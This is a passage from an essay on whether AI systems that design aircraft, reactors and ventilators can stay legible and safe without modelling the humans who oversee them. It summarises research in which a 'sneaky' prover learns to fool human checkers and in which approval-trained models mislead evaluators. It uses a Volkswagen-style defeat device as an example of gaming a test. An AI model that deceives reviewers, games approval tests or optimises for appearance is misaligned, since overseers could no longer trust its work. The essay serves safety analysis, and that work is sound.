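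AI companies now use formal proof checking on research mathematics. In February 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to tell without expert review whether ordinary written proofs at this level are correct. In August the company released ten results on old problems. Quartz (2026) reported that the manuscript ran to 249 pages and that the Lean versions had a "sorry" count of zero. Lean users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so a count of zero means that no step was left out.

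In October, OpenAI published a much larger set of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. A tired referee can easily miss a sign error, but Lean's kernel would reject any step that depended on it.

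People still have to read the statement of the theorem. The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement, but not that the statement expresses what people wanted. Suppose an AI proves that a viewing platform will hold any load that is greater than 12 tonnes and less than 10 tonnes. No load meets both conditions, so the theorem is true of any platform, however weak. A real mistake of this kind would be harder to spot, because the contradiction might be between two definitions several pages apart.

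Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof. OpenAI's ten August results took about 25 pages each, while a statement may take only a few lines plus the definitions it uses. People can also write the formal statement themselves before the AI starts, so that the AI can't choose one that reads well but means little. The AI then supplies only the proof, which doesn't have to be readable.

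Checkable proofs are less useful for bridges than for prime numbers, because a proof that a bridge is safe depends on assumptions about the loads, the properties of the steel and the behaviour of the people who cross it. The engineers of the Millennium Bridge could have correctly proved that it would stay steady if walkers' sideways pushes cancelled out, and it would still have swayed because the pushes did not cancel out. With a proof, reviewers have to check the assumptions instead of the design, and the assumptions about people are often the hardest to judge.

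A checked proof does not give anyone understanding either. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that an independent group of mathematicians who advised OpenAI called the October release the start of a process, because people need time to understand the work and fit it into existing mathematics. People had edited one of the best-known results, about the Riemann zeta function, to make it easier to read. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI promises better exposition in future releases. Mathematicians need this exposition because they want to learn from a proof. An owner who only wants a bridge to stay up could do without an explanation of its design until the bridge needs changing.

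### Training an AI to be readable

Developers can also train for legibility directly. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and his colleagues at OpenAI studied language models that solved school mathematics problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its written solutions became harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging those from a less heavily trained model.

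The researchers addressed this with a prover–verifier game. A small network called the verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model is trained in two versions. The "helpful" prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that it accepts. The verifier then trains on solutions from both, and the cycle repeats. As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool, and people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although no human rated them during the game. In exchange for this readability, the helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only to be correct.

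People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The prover had practised deceiving only a small network, but that skill carried over to humans. This suggests that developers can't keep an AI from learning to fool people just by keeping human reviewers out of its training. However, both provers had learned from human writing before the game began, so the experiment doesn't show that a system ignorant of people would acquire the same skill.

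Training on human approval seems to be worse. Also in 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models to give answers that human evaluators would like, then asked people to judge the answers within a time limit. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions on long texts and 18 for programming problems. If the reviewers of the transit system had originally passed 5% of bad designs, a rise of 24 points would cut the chance that a passed design is good from 68% to about 27%. The study comes close to directly demonstrating what Kumar and Garrabrant feared, and it used only ordinary training that was not intended to make the models deceptive.

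Dropping the human ratings brings back the problem of the chips. In 2025 Arun Jose examined 14 models that developers had trained to reason step by step, mostly by rewarding correct results. Many of them wrote partly unreadable reasoning followed by a clear answer, so an overseer who saw only the answer would not know how strange the reasoning was.

### Formats, readers and overseers

How much a designing AI has to know about people to produce legible work depends on what kind of legibility its overseers want.

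A fixed output format is often enough to make a design checkable. Engineers can require the AI to give every dimension in millimetres, list the loads it considered, use parts from an approved catalogue, or write its proofs in Lean. The people who write these rules know what readers need, but the AI can follow them without that knowledge, as it follows the overhang rule for a 3D printer. Formats work best when the design consists of familiar pieces or when a program does the checking. They fail when a design is new in a way that the people who wrote the format didn't anticipate. For example, the QR-code chips fit the standard format for a chip layout, but nobody can read them.

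An AI that explains something unfamiliar needs a reader model, a representation of what a competent reader can follow. It uses this model to judge which steps an engineer will find obvious and which comparison will help. Claude drew on this kind of knowledge when it described a patch of metal as a capacitor, a component every circuit designer knows. A reader model is at least a set of behavioural statistics and more often a decision model, because it has to predict what a reader will conclude from a new sentence. Developers can put the reader model in a separate explainer, as Zhou and Sengupta did in the first half of their experiment, and check the explanations against a simulation.

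An AI doesn't need a model of its overseer to produce designs that the overseer can check. A proof or a circuit diagram is just as clear to an engineer who has no say in the decision. AIs learn to model their overseers because of how developers score them, for example when reviewers overrate tidy drawings. Developers could instead plant errors in some of the designs, show the AI's explanations to engineers who don't approve anything, and reward the AI when those engineers judge the designs correctly. The AI would then have nothing to gain by making a bad design look good, though it would still learn what engineers can follow.

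An AI that knows what a typical structural engineer overlooks still poses a risk, because it then knows something about any overseer who is a typical structural engineer. The fewer people who can judge a kind of design, the less a model of its readers differs from a model of its overseers. If only five specialists at a regulator understand a new type of reactor, an AI that learns to explain the reactor to specialists has learned to explain it to those five.

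## Regulatory approval

Aircraft, drugs and reactors all need an authority's approval before use, and the officials who grant it oversee any AI that designed the product. If only five specialists understand a new reactor, they may also be the ones who decide whether it can be built. An AI that had to persuade these officials would need a model of its overseers.

Whether an AI designer has to persuade regulators depends on what getting approval involves. Suppose a rule requires an aircraft to stay controllable in a 17-knot wind from any direction. Meeting that rule is an aerodynamics problem. Proving that the aircraft meets it takes records of test flights, and a company can tell the AI beforehand which records the authority demands and in what format. But if the company wants to replace half of the flights with a simulation, it has to persuade someone at the authority, who can refuse, that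 the simulation is good enough. Of these three tasks, only persuasion plainly requires a model of the institution, because the answer depends on what its officials believe, what they have accepted before and what they are afraid of missing.

### How an air taxi gets its certificate

The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. The process involves criteria, evidence and persuasion, and officials have to use judgement at most steps.

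| Step | What has to be settled | Where the outcome depends on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Dates and paperwork | Hardly anywhere |
| Certification basis | Which existing rules apply | What kind of aircraft an unusual design is |
| Special conditions | Extra rules for novel features | Whether a feature is novel, and what would make it as safe as a familiar one |
| Means of compliance | How the company will prove that it meets each rule | Whether the FAA accepts the method |
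| Tests and analysis | Whether the results are within the limits | Little for measurements, more for pilots' opinions of how the aircraft handles |
| Finding | Whether to issue the certificate | Whether one strength makes up for another weakness, and whether anything else is unsafe |

Joby Aviation, a Californian company, applied on 2 November 2018 to certify an electric air taxi, the JAS4-1. The aircraft carries a pilot and four passengers, takes off like a helicopter, and tilts its six propellers forward to cruise like an aeroplane. The FAA's *Special Class Airworthiness Criteria for the Joby Aero, Inc. Model JAS4-1 Powered-Lift* (2024) records how the agency decided which rules the aircraft should meet.

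The FAA has one set of rules for small aeroplanes and another for helicopters. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the FAA first planned to treat winged air taxis as small aeroplanes with special conditions, then decided in April 2022 to put them in a special class, with criteria written for each model. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, found that the agency had made limited progress on the question for over four years because its staff disagreed, and that the change surprised the industry. A designer could not have predicted the decision from knowledge of aerodynamics. The companies' staff didn't predict it either, although they understood people and had a strong interest in the outcome.

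An ordinary aeroplane with one strange feature would have received special conditions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special conditions*, the FAA writes these when a "novel or unusual design feature" makes the existing rules inadequate, and they must provide a level of safety equivalent to those rules. They apply at first to a single product. For example, the FAA's *Special conditions Aviation Technology Group, Inc., Javelin Model 100 Series airplane* initially cover only that model, and extend to a later model on the same certificate if it has the same feature. The special class procedure also requires equivalent safety, but for the whole aircraft.

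The FAA published draft criteria for the JAS4-1 in November 2022 and received comments from 46 organisations and individuals, including Joby's competitors, a pilots' union and several foreign aviation authorities. It then decided which of their suggestions to accept.

A designer could have foreseen some of these decisions from physics. The draft used the phrase "loss of thrust", which came from older rules written for an engine that had stopped completely. On the JAS4-1, a fault might instead make an engine produce too much thrust or leave it pointing the wrong way. The FAA wrote a new definition, "critical change of thrust", that covers the direction of the thrust as well as its size. An AI that knew nothing about the FAA could have found these failures and designed for them, since they endanger the aircraft whether or not a rule covers them.

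Other decisions were matters of policy. Several commenters wanted a higher safety target, and some suggested adopting the European rules. The FAA declined to adopt them and created two levels of approval, "increased" and "essential." Only the increased level requires that the aircraft be able to reach its destination or an alternative landing site after any failure that isn't extremely improbable. The FAA also dropped a proposed requirement for a device to scare off birds, and added the minimum wind of 17 knots, in line with its rules for helicopters.

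Joby then had to agree with the FAA on how to prove compliance. Many of the criteria specify what the aircraft must achieve but not how to demonstrate it, and the FAA had not accepted any industry standard for aircraft of this type. The FAA therefore settles the methods through issue papers, in which it and the company work out their positions on a disputed point.

Even the tests leave room for judgement. Joby's JAS4-1 must be controllable without "exceptional piloting skill, alertness, or strength", and pilots have to fly it to decide whether it is. Joby applied for certification eight years ago, and Asianet Newsable's *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat* reports that it has finished three of the five stages. On 30 October 2026 the company said that its share of the fourth stage was 83% complete and the FAA's was 78% complete. According to AVweb's *Joby, Archer Push Initial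 Passenger Operations to 2027*, FAA pilots have yet to make the official test flights, and Joby has not announced a date for the certificate.

Before approving a design, the FAA must find that it meets every applicable requirement, or that other factors compensate for any it doesn't meet. The Code of Federal Regulations also requires the FAA to find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. The regulations don't list every such feature, so a design can satisfy every written rule and still fail. In its instructions, the FAA (2017) tells certification staff to use "good judgment" as well, because no set of instructions can cover every situation.

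### Arguing during the review

The FAA tries to settle the criteria for a novel aircraft before the main tests, whereas in American reactor licensing much of the argument takes place during the review. The nuclear regulator, the NRC, reads the application and sends the company formal requests for additional information, which typically take 60 to 90 days each to deal with. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the review of a small reactor by the company NuScale, which produced more than 4,000 such questions. NuScale spent over $500 million and two million hours of work on its application.

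Some of that effort went into debates between the company and the NRC's staff over which accidents the reactor had to withstand, because the rules didn't clearly define a "credible" event. Different members of staff could also interpret the same requirement differently, so an AI predicting the outcome would have needed to know who was reviewing the chapter.

The NRC has since finished a new set of rules for advanced reactors, known as Part 53. The rules change the criteria, but companies and officials still exchange documents in the same way. Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) reports that an order by President Trump gives the NRC 18 months to decide on an application. Officials will still need to use judgement, but they will have less time to do so.

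### Volkswagen's defeat device

So far, persuasion has seemed the only part of approval that requires knowledge of an institution. A company can also get approval by deceiving the authority, which may require very little knowledge of it.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. During a test, a driver takes the car through a fixed schedule of speeds in a laboratory, with its driven wheels on rollers. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched test conditions, the car ran its emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back and released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, or about 2.8 grams a mile against the American limit of 0.07. The company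 admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

The software contained an overseer model, because it included facts about how the people who approve cars do their work. There were only a few of these facts, all about a laboratory routine, and they describe human beings less well than the handling times for a screw do. The software also didn't have to charm or mislead anyone at the agency in conversation.

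The case also shows exactly how optimising for approval differs from optimising for safety. Let e(c) be a car's emissions in driving conditions c, and let L be the legal limit. What the public needs is

e(c) ≤ L for all conditions c in which people drive

but what the car needs to pass is

e(c) ≤ L for all conditions c in T

where T is the much smaller set of conditions in the test. If the car can't tell whether it is in T, the designer has to make it clean more or less everywhere, and a pass is good evidence. If the car can tell, the cheapest design is clean in T and dirty elsewhere, and a pass is evidence of almost nothing.

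Volkswagen's engineers cheated emissions tests on purpose, but an optimiser that knows nothing about people or regulators could end up doing the same. Suppose a company lets a program tune the engine's controls and scores it on fuel consumption on the road, provided the car passes the laboratory emissions test. If the program can read the steering sensor, it may learn to limit emissions only when the wheel is still, as it is during the test.

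The Volkswagen emissions case is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace human reviewers with physical measurements. Kumar and Garrabrant's audit argument concerns reviewers who are swayed by what looks good, but the laboratory's instruments measured the exhaust correctly. The test failed because the cars could be designed to recognise it. A test the designer can't recognise is harder to cheat, however much the designer knows about people. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by putting portable equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The European Union has required road tests for new models since 2017.

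### AI on both sides of the desk

Companies have begun to use AI to write their applications. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a Microsoft tool based on the language model GPT-4o drafted one chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. Nuclear safety analysts estimated that starting from the draft would save about half the time of writing by hand, but nobody timed the same chapter written both ways.

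The analysts also found serious errors. The draft described emergency cooling and boric acid systems that belong to other types of reactor. It gave the power as 600 megawatts, although the test building can host at most 20. In places it contained leftover conversation between the AI agents that had written it. The researchers used GPT-4o, which was already an old model, because government cloud rules prevented them from using a newer one.

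A later trial looked better. According to the Department of Energy (2026), software from the company Everstar turned an existing safety analysis into a 208-page document in the NRC's format in one day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks. It also identified missing information. An expert then checked the document and judged it to be good quality, but the one day doesn't include this check. In medicine, Weave Bio uses language models to prepare applications for drug trials, according to Drug Discovery News.

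The NRC has built its own AI tool, SimplifAI, for its staff. Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* describes its use in reviewing a plant's request to run at higher power, which involves about 120 technical areas and 17 branches of the agency. The tool summarises applications, compares them with earlier ones and checks whether they include the required parts. Nakanishi gives no measured results, and stresses that the tool assists human reviewers and doesn't replace their judgement.

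The FDA has gone further, at least in how many people use its system. In December 2025 it announced that more than 70% of its staff had used Elsa, its language model, and that it was giving them AI agents for more complex work, including reviews of products before they go on sale. The law firm Fox Rothschild repeats the agency's claim that jobs which took reviewers two or three days now take six minutes. However, Fierce Biotech's *FDA adopts agentic artificial intelligence in latest push* mentions reports that early versions of Elsa made mistakes when asked to name the FDA's leaders or summarise information about approved products.

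Applicants are already adapting. Fox Rothschild advises them to make their submissions "AI-ready", with consistent terms, tighter cross-references and conclusions clearly traceable to the data. The American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* says engineers may come to write source documents so that AI can parse them. This is good advice, and following it makes honest documents easier to check. But it also means fitting a submission to the reviewer's routine, and a company that knew the routine well enough could fit a bad submission to it too.

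### Predicting a reviewer's objections

No one has published a measurement of how well any of these systems predicts what a human reviewer will object to. The function that comes closest to predicting objections is SimplifAI's check of a new application against the NRC's past requests for information. If reviewers asked twenty earlier applicants about the same valve, the tool can flag that the new application doesn't discuss it. Everstar's software also finds gaps, and the Department of Energy plans to add an agent that will check drafts against the NRC's guidance. But checking a draft against guidance predicts an objection only where officials follow the text.

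Dave and colleagues built something closer to a simulated reviewer. In their pilot, two AI agents, one playing the regulator and the other the applicant, discussed a hypothetical application for software that monitors a sodium system. The regulator's agent asked how often the software would raise false alarms, received an answer, and asked a follow-up question. The two rounds took less than two minutes in total. In a second exchange, the regulator's agent learned that the test reports had not had an independent quality review, and drafted a formal objection for a human official to confirm. Nobody compared its questions with those real reviewers would have asked.

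The researchers estimate that such agents could cut the cost of answering 4,000 questions from $89 million to between $21 million and $44 million, and the time from 42 months to 15. These savings come from a model that uses the researchers' own estimates of automation rates. They assume that agents could take over 70–98% of the human work on routine questions but only 40–65% on novel ones, for which specialists would still have to review the answers. Of the 1,236 NRC documents they analysed, 95% met no blocking issue, meaning that the work wasn't held up by something like a missing answer from a supplier, but many of these still called for new analysis.

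A real predictor of objections would not be hard to start building. NRC applications and the staff's questions about them are largely public, and Dave and colleagues sorted their documents on their own computers with an openly available model. The NRC tells its staff to explain in each question why the issue matters and which regulation it rests on, so these questions provide thousands of labelled examples of what worries a reviewer.

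A company could use the predictions to fix weaknesses before filing, which would be good for everyone. It could also use them to find weaknesses that reviewers won't ask about. Slow human review currently limits this, because at 60 to 90 days a round, an applicant can try only four to six answers a year on the NRC. A simulated reviewer that takes a minute would allow 1,440 a day, and an AI that kept whichever version drew the fewest objections would be optimising strongly for approval.

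### Leaving the submission to people

A company can avoid most of this by keeping the designing AI away from the regulator. Human staff handle the application, and the AI sees only the test criteria, such as the 17 knots and a limit on how fast the aircraft may descend without power. It doesn't see the officials' names, questions or past decisions. If the company wants help with the paperwork, a separate language model can draft it.

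This should work well for a new version of a familiar product, because the criteria and accepted test methods exist before the design begins. Staff also have to withhold or vary some tests so that the AI can't make a product comply only while it is being tested, as Volkswagen's software did with emissions.

The criteria for a novel product arrive late. The FAA published Joby's final criteria five years and four months after the company applied, and an AI that waited for them would have been idle until then. The staff would have to guess what the FAA would require and give the AI provisional targets. If they guessed wrong, the AI would have to redesign the aircraft, perhaps more than once. Redesign during a review is expensive even without AI. When NuScale changed the valves of its emergency cooling system, much of the review had to be redone.

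The AI's choices also affect how much discretion officials have. A company could keep the criteria fixed by forbidding any feature that would need special conditions, but that rule would have excluded the JAS4-1. A better instruction would be to match the safety of existing products. The FAA explains its requirement for a controlled emergency landing as the equivalent of an aeroplane's ability to glide and a helicopter's ability to descend on a freely spinning rotor. An AI could calculate how hard aeroplanes and helicopters land without power and design the new aircraft to land no harder, without knowing who will judge it. Officials might still want something different, but their objections would then correct a design that was aimed at safety from the start.

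Human staff can do this for one unusual aircraft at a time. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that a few of its interviewees feared the present approach would take too long if manufacturers proposed many different designs. An AI that kept inventing new kinds of aircraft would make the delay much worse.

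## Leaving the human-facing judgements to humans

The recurring remedy for pumps, presses and aircraft is for people to make the judgements about other people and give the designing AI only the result, such as a battery life or a wind speed. Whether this can work for a whole product depends on how often the people and the AI have to consult each other, and on what the AI learns about people from those exchanges.

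### Drexler's architecture

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on molecular nanotechnology, has described this division of labour in the most detail. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) assumed that AI systems can already improve themselves, that nobody understands how they work internally or has solved the problem of controlling them, and that commercial pressure ensures people will use them anyway. He wanted low-risk ways to use such systems until the control problem is solved, and engineering was his main example.

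His engineering system consists of separate specialists, most of them AIs with narrow knowledge. The user talks to a "chat-and-sketch-bot", which discusses the project in words and diagrams and produces annotated drawings and tables of performance criteria. A specification generator turns these into a formal, essentially physical description of the task. Design generators then propose candidates, and evaluators test them in simulation and score them. A curator stores good new designs in a catalogue. An explainer translates physical descriptions back into a form the bot can show the user. It also reports any requirements that are ambiguous, contradict each other or cannot be met, so the user can revise them.

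Only the bot, the specification generator and the explainer have anything to do with people. Drexler says this part of the system "plays no role in engineering tasks per se". The design generators receive a physics problem and return a solution.

To keep the inner specialists ignorant, Drexler would begin with what he calls distillation, in which a capable AI rewrites an AI as the smallest program that can still learn well. Facts about the world take up space and are easy to teach later, so the rewriting tends to remove them. Drexler compares the result to an infant, who can learn any language but doesn't yet know any words. The program can't work out the missing vocabulary by reasoning, because logic alone doesn't determine whether the words should be English or Klingon.

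The builders then teach each copy only what its speciality requires, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. An AI that designs hypersonic aircraft would learn about structures, heat and airflow but nothing about language or politics. Finally, each task begins from the same saved state, so the system keeps nothing it learned about its users during the last job. Starting from the same state also makes the system's behaviour consistent and easier to debug.

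Drexler acknowledged that builders may find it extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from a sample of everyday knowledge. He also acknowledged that safe parts can combine into a dangerous system, and that the reasoning from ends to means used to design a circuit is continuous with that used to plan a strategy. He concluded that his techniques can't ensure safety by themselves.

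### Who writes the specification

Drexler's interface is an AI that deals with people. It contains information about the user's language and preferences, and an overseer model if the user also approves the designs. It can't design a valve, but it controls which problems the design generators have to solve and how the results are explained to the user. A fault in that explanation could make a poor design sound excellent even if the rest of the system worked perfectly.

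In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant propose a rule against help from systems that model humans, and that rule would exclude this interface. Human engineers would then have to write a physical description that left nothing to common sense. A colleague would know roughly what "quiet" means on a drawing of a bedside machine, but an AI without human models needs a limit in decibels, at a stated distance and at every motor speed. People who write such lists leave things out, and a language model is good at asking about the gaps.

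A company could have a language model question the user and draft the specification, then have human engineers read the formal version and sign it. The designing AI would receive only what the engineers had signed, and its results would come back as measurements instead of the language model's summary. The language model might still lead people towards a bad specification. But a specification is usually much shorter than the design that satisfies it, so people have a better chance of catching the mistake there, just as they have a better chance of catching a mistake in a theorem's statement than in its proof.

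### A home ventilator

Suppose a company wants a home ventilator, a machine that pushes air into the lungs of someone who can't breathe well enough alone. The work might divide as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | What reaches the designing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Size and pressure of each breath | Doctors | Ranges in litres and pascals |
| Noise beside a sleeping patient | Patients and families | A limit in decibels at a set distance |
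| Battery life | Specialists who know about power cuts and forgetful carers | A number of hours |
| When the alarm sounds | Nurses and human factors specialists | Thresholds of pressure and time |
| Weight | Carers who have to lift the machine | A limit in kilograms |
| Blower, valves, sensors and circuits | The designing AI | Nothing more |
| Which finished design to build | The company | One choice among several candidates |

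The specialists can give the AI most of these decisions once, as a number, but the battery is less simple. Assume that the machine draws 30 watts and that a kilogram of cells stores 250 watt-hours. Twelve hours of battery life then requires 360 watt-hours, or 1.44 kg of cells, and the AI may report that no design meets both this requirement and the weight limit. Giving up four hours would save 0.48 kg. The AI can't decide whether that is worthwhile, because that depends on whether families worry more about a power cut or about carrying the machine to the car. The specialists couldn't have decided it beforehand either, because they didn't know how heavy the rest of the machine would be.

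The company can avoid many such exchanges by asking the AI for the lightest design for 4, 8 and 12 hours at each of several noise limits. People would then choose among the designs with the trade-offs in front of them. This approach suits an AI better than a human team because an AI can produce dozens of designs almost as easily as one.

A menu covers only the qualities somebody thought to put on it. The winning ventilator might meet the decibel limit but still have a faint whistle that keeps patients awake. The company would find this out when somebody slept beside a prototype, and would then have to add a rule about pure tones and send the job back.

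### Over the wall

Manufacturers have long experience of separating designers from the people who understand the consequences of a design. In many companies the design department used to finish its drawings and pass them to production, which engineers call throwing the design "over the wall". Production then found parts it couldn't make or assemble at a sensible cost, and sent the drawings back. By then changes were expensive, because other parts of the product depended on the ones that had to change.

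Design for manufacture developed largely in response to this. Walleigh (1989), in *Product Design for Low‐Cost Manufacturing*, urged manufacturing managers and design engineers to work together from the start, because even the most efficient factory can't make up for a bad design. In Wharton Magazine's *The Inside Story of Product Design*, the engineering professor Karl Ulrich likewise describes successful companies as those where design, manufacturing and marketing collaborate. The US Department of Energy's *Design for Manufacturing* (2021), a training module for new companies, still lists designing products that are too complex to make or assemble at scale as a common mistake.

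Drexler's architecture deliberately divides the design process, but this history counts against it less than it seems to. He describes engineering as a constant two-way exchange of tasks and candidate solutions, and the specification generator and the explainer exist to carry that exchange across the divide. Companies also remedied the problem without removing the division by writing down what production staff knew. Boothroyd and Dewhurst's assembly time tables let a designer find out that a part is awkward to fit without meeting the person who will fit it.

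The other remedy, the joint team, is harder to copy. A designer who has worked beside machinists for a year can guess what they will object to and change the drawing before they see it, which saves a round of review. An AI that knows nothing about patients can't make the equivalent guess about a ventilator, so it has to send the design to humans for review and revise it afterwards.

In 1997 the engineering researchers Robert Smith and Steven Eppinger published a model of this kind of rework. A version with two tasks is enough here. Let S be the hours that people need for a first specification and D the hours of work in a first design. Suppose that each hour spent on the specification creates a hours of redesign, and each hour of design work creates b hours of rethinking the specification. When the rework finally dies away, the people have spent

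(S + bD)/(1 − ab)

hours in total. If S and D are both 100, a is 0.5 and b is 0.4, that comes to 140/0.8 = 175 hours. An AI might do its own share in an afternoon, but the people would still need 175 hours instead of 100. If every design reopened twice as many questions, so that b rose to 0.8, they would need 300 hours. If ab reached 1, the work would never settle at all.

A faster designer doesn't help much once people are the bottleneck. Reducing b, the amount of rethinking that each design causes, helps more. Menus, tables and standard parts all do this. A familiar product has a low b because people already know what they want from it. For a completely new machine, b is probably high, because nobody knows which questions matter until they have seen a few designs.

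### How much the design settles

The harm from a poor exchange between the two sides also depends on how much people can correct afterwards. Textbooks often claim that design determines 70%, 80% or even 90% of what a product costs to make. If so, a factory could do little to correct a design that an isolated AI had based on wrong assumptions about how the product would be built.

In *Does Product Design Really Determine 80% of Manufacturing Cost?*, Ulrich and Pearson (1993) looked for the evidence that design determines most of a product's manufacturing cost. They traced one textbook's figure of 70% through a trade magazine to an internal study at Ford, where an employee told them, "Oh, that was just an informal survey, I wouldn't base too much on it." A figure of 80% came from engineers at Rolls-Royce who had examined 2,000 drawings of parts. The engineers had found that 80% of the opportunities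 to cut costs required a change to the design, which is different from finding that design determines 80% of the cost.

Ulrich and Pearson also doubted that the claim means anything definite. A share of the cost has to be measured against some total, and cost has no upper limit. A badly run plastics factory could let its yield of good parts fall from 99% to 1%, and the cost of each part would keep rising. Even a cost that the design determines may be beyond the designer's control. If an electrical component has to contain a certain amount of gold for physical reasons, the firm may save more by trading gold well than by hiring better designers.

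They proposed a measurable comparison. Let C(i, j) be the cost of making design i in manufacturing system j. The spread of C across designs in one factory shows how much design matters, and the spread across factories for one design shows how much manufacturing matters. They took apart 18 automatic drip coffee makers, which made equally good coffee according to Consumer Reports. They counted the parts, weighed the plastic, asked suppliers for prices and estimated the cost of each machine under a range of manufacturing conditions. Differences in design affected cost slightly less than differences in manufacturing did.

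The result depends on the assumed range of wages, yields and productivity. It also covers only one mature product, whose manufacturers had presumably learned from one another. Still, it shows that the usual percentage is folklore and that production can matter about as much as design.

Barton, Love and Taylor also disputed the 70% figure in *Design determines 70% of cost* (2001), arguing that cost depends on chains of decisions that continue through the rest of the business. Their experiments with a simulated company showed a benefit from design tools that take account of the business as it is and will be, rather than an ideal one. Cooper and Slagmulder, in *Integrated Cost Management Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, point out that many firms still work hard to cut costs after the design stage, which they would be unlikely to do if nearly all costs were already fixed.

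If the critics are right, people have more room to repair an isolated designer's mistakes about cost than the slogan suggests. Barton and his colleagues' argument also makes the specification harder to write, because it should include facts such as which machines will be idle next spring and which supplier is about to close, and somebody has to keep those facts up to date. Most of them are not about how people think, so they could go to a STEM AI without much risk. None of this helps with safety, though, because even a well-run factory will build a ventilator with a confusing alarm if the design includes one.

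### What people's choices reveal

Every time people choose among designs, they send information back across the boundary. Choosing one of 8 candidates sends at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so 100 rounds send at most 300. The amount is often lower. If people pick a clearly superior candidate nine times out of ten and the others equally rarely, each round sends only about 0.75 bits. Much of the information is also about ventilators rather than the people choosing them.

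Reviewers' comments carry far more information than their choices. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that ordinary English contains roughly one bit per letter. By that measure, a 100-word explanation of why a reviewer disliked a design contains about 500 bits, more than the 100 rounds of choosing without comment. A company that wanted to keep its AI ignorant about people would let reviewers choose designs but not explain their choices, and would lose most of what they could teach it.

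Reviewers' choices can favour flattering designs even when the AI knows nothing about people. Suppose that a design's appeal to reviewers is the sum of its real quality and some misleading attractiveness, and that the two are independent and vary equally. If one point is the standard deviation of either, the most appealing of 8 random designs will seem about 2.0 points better than average, but only 1.0 of that will be real quality. The rest is misleading attractiveness that the reviewers have selected. This is outer-loop selection, the pressure towards pleasing reviewers that arises when humans repeatedly reject, revise and rerun. If each round starts from the last winner, the misleading part can keep growing, and it may grow fastest once real quality is close to its physical limit.

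Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than direct optimisation for approval because humans reject and revise only occasionally, whereas a system with a human model can use that model throughout its search. In the same example, an AI with an accurate model of its reviewers could compare a million candidates before showing anybody one. Picking the best-looking of a million amounts to about 20 bits of selection, and the chosen candidate would have, on average, about 3.4 points of misleading attractiveness instead of 1.0.

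Drexler's restarts limit the damage further. If the AI begins every round from the same saved state, it has no memory of the previous 99 choices and can't learn about the reviewers from them. But he proposed restarts to stop a system from learning from one task to the next, and people's preferences can still accumulate in the catalogue if people decide what goes into it. Drexler's proposal that the curator select designs for novelty and performance is safer. Preferences can also accumulate in the saved state itself, because engineers who dislike what the AI produces will eventually retrain it or adjust its evaluators. Every later restart then begins from a version people kept because they liked its work.

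A company could guard against this by counting such revisions and bringing in new reviewers, with different blind spots, for the final audit.

### Scientific tools that know only science

The arrangement is worthwhile only if the inner part can be very capable while knowing almost nothing about people. Some scientific tools already meet this condition. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence and gives a confidence score for the prediction. Biologists decide which protein to study, whether the prediction is good enough and what to test in the laboratory. DeepMind and its partners have published predictions for over 200 million proteins, and the work won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

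A little information about people still gets in. AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had chosen to measure, often because a protein mattered in medicine, so its training data partly reflect what people worry about. Kumar and Garrabrant expected this sort of leak even from tasks that look independent of people, but this one would not help an AI deceive a reviewer.

Protein folding was an unusually convenient problem, however. Biologists had agreed on the question long before AlphaFold existed, they could check an answer against a measured structure, and the answer didn't depend on what patients wanted. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that an AI can do valuable work without knowing about people, but weak evidence that the design of a whole ventilator could be divided as neatly between humans and an AI.

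### Filtering the training data

Developers who want a more general designer will be tempted to start from a language model. They could try to keep it ignorant of people by removing some of the human writing from its training data. Researchers have tested this kind of filtering mostly on medicine and dangerous biology.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. They listed terms common in texts relevant to biological weapons, and their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a test where models rated each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biology relevant to weapons. They did about as well as unfiltered models on other tasks. This kind of filtering took less than 1% of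 the computing power needed for training.

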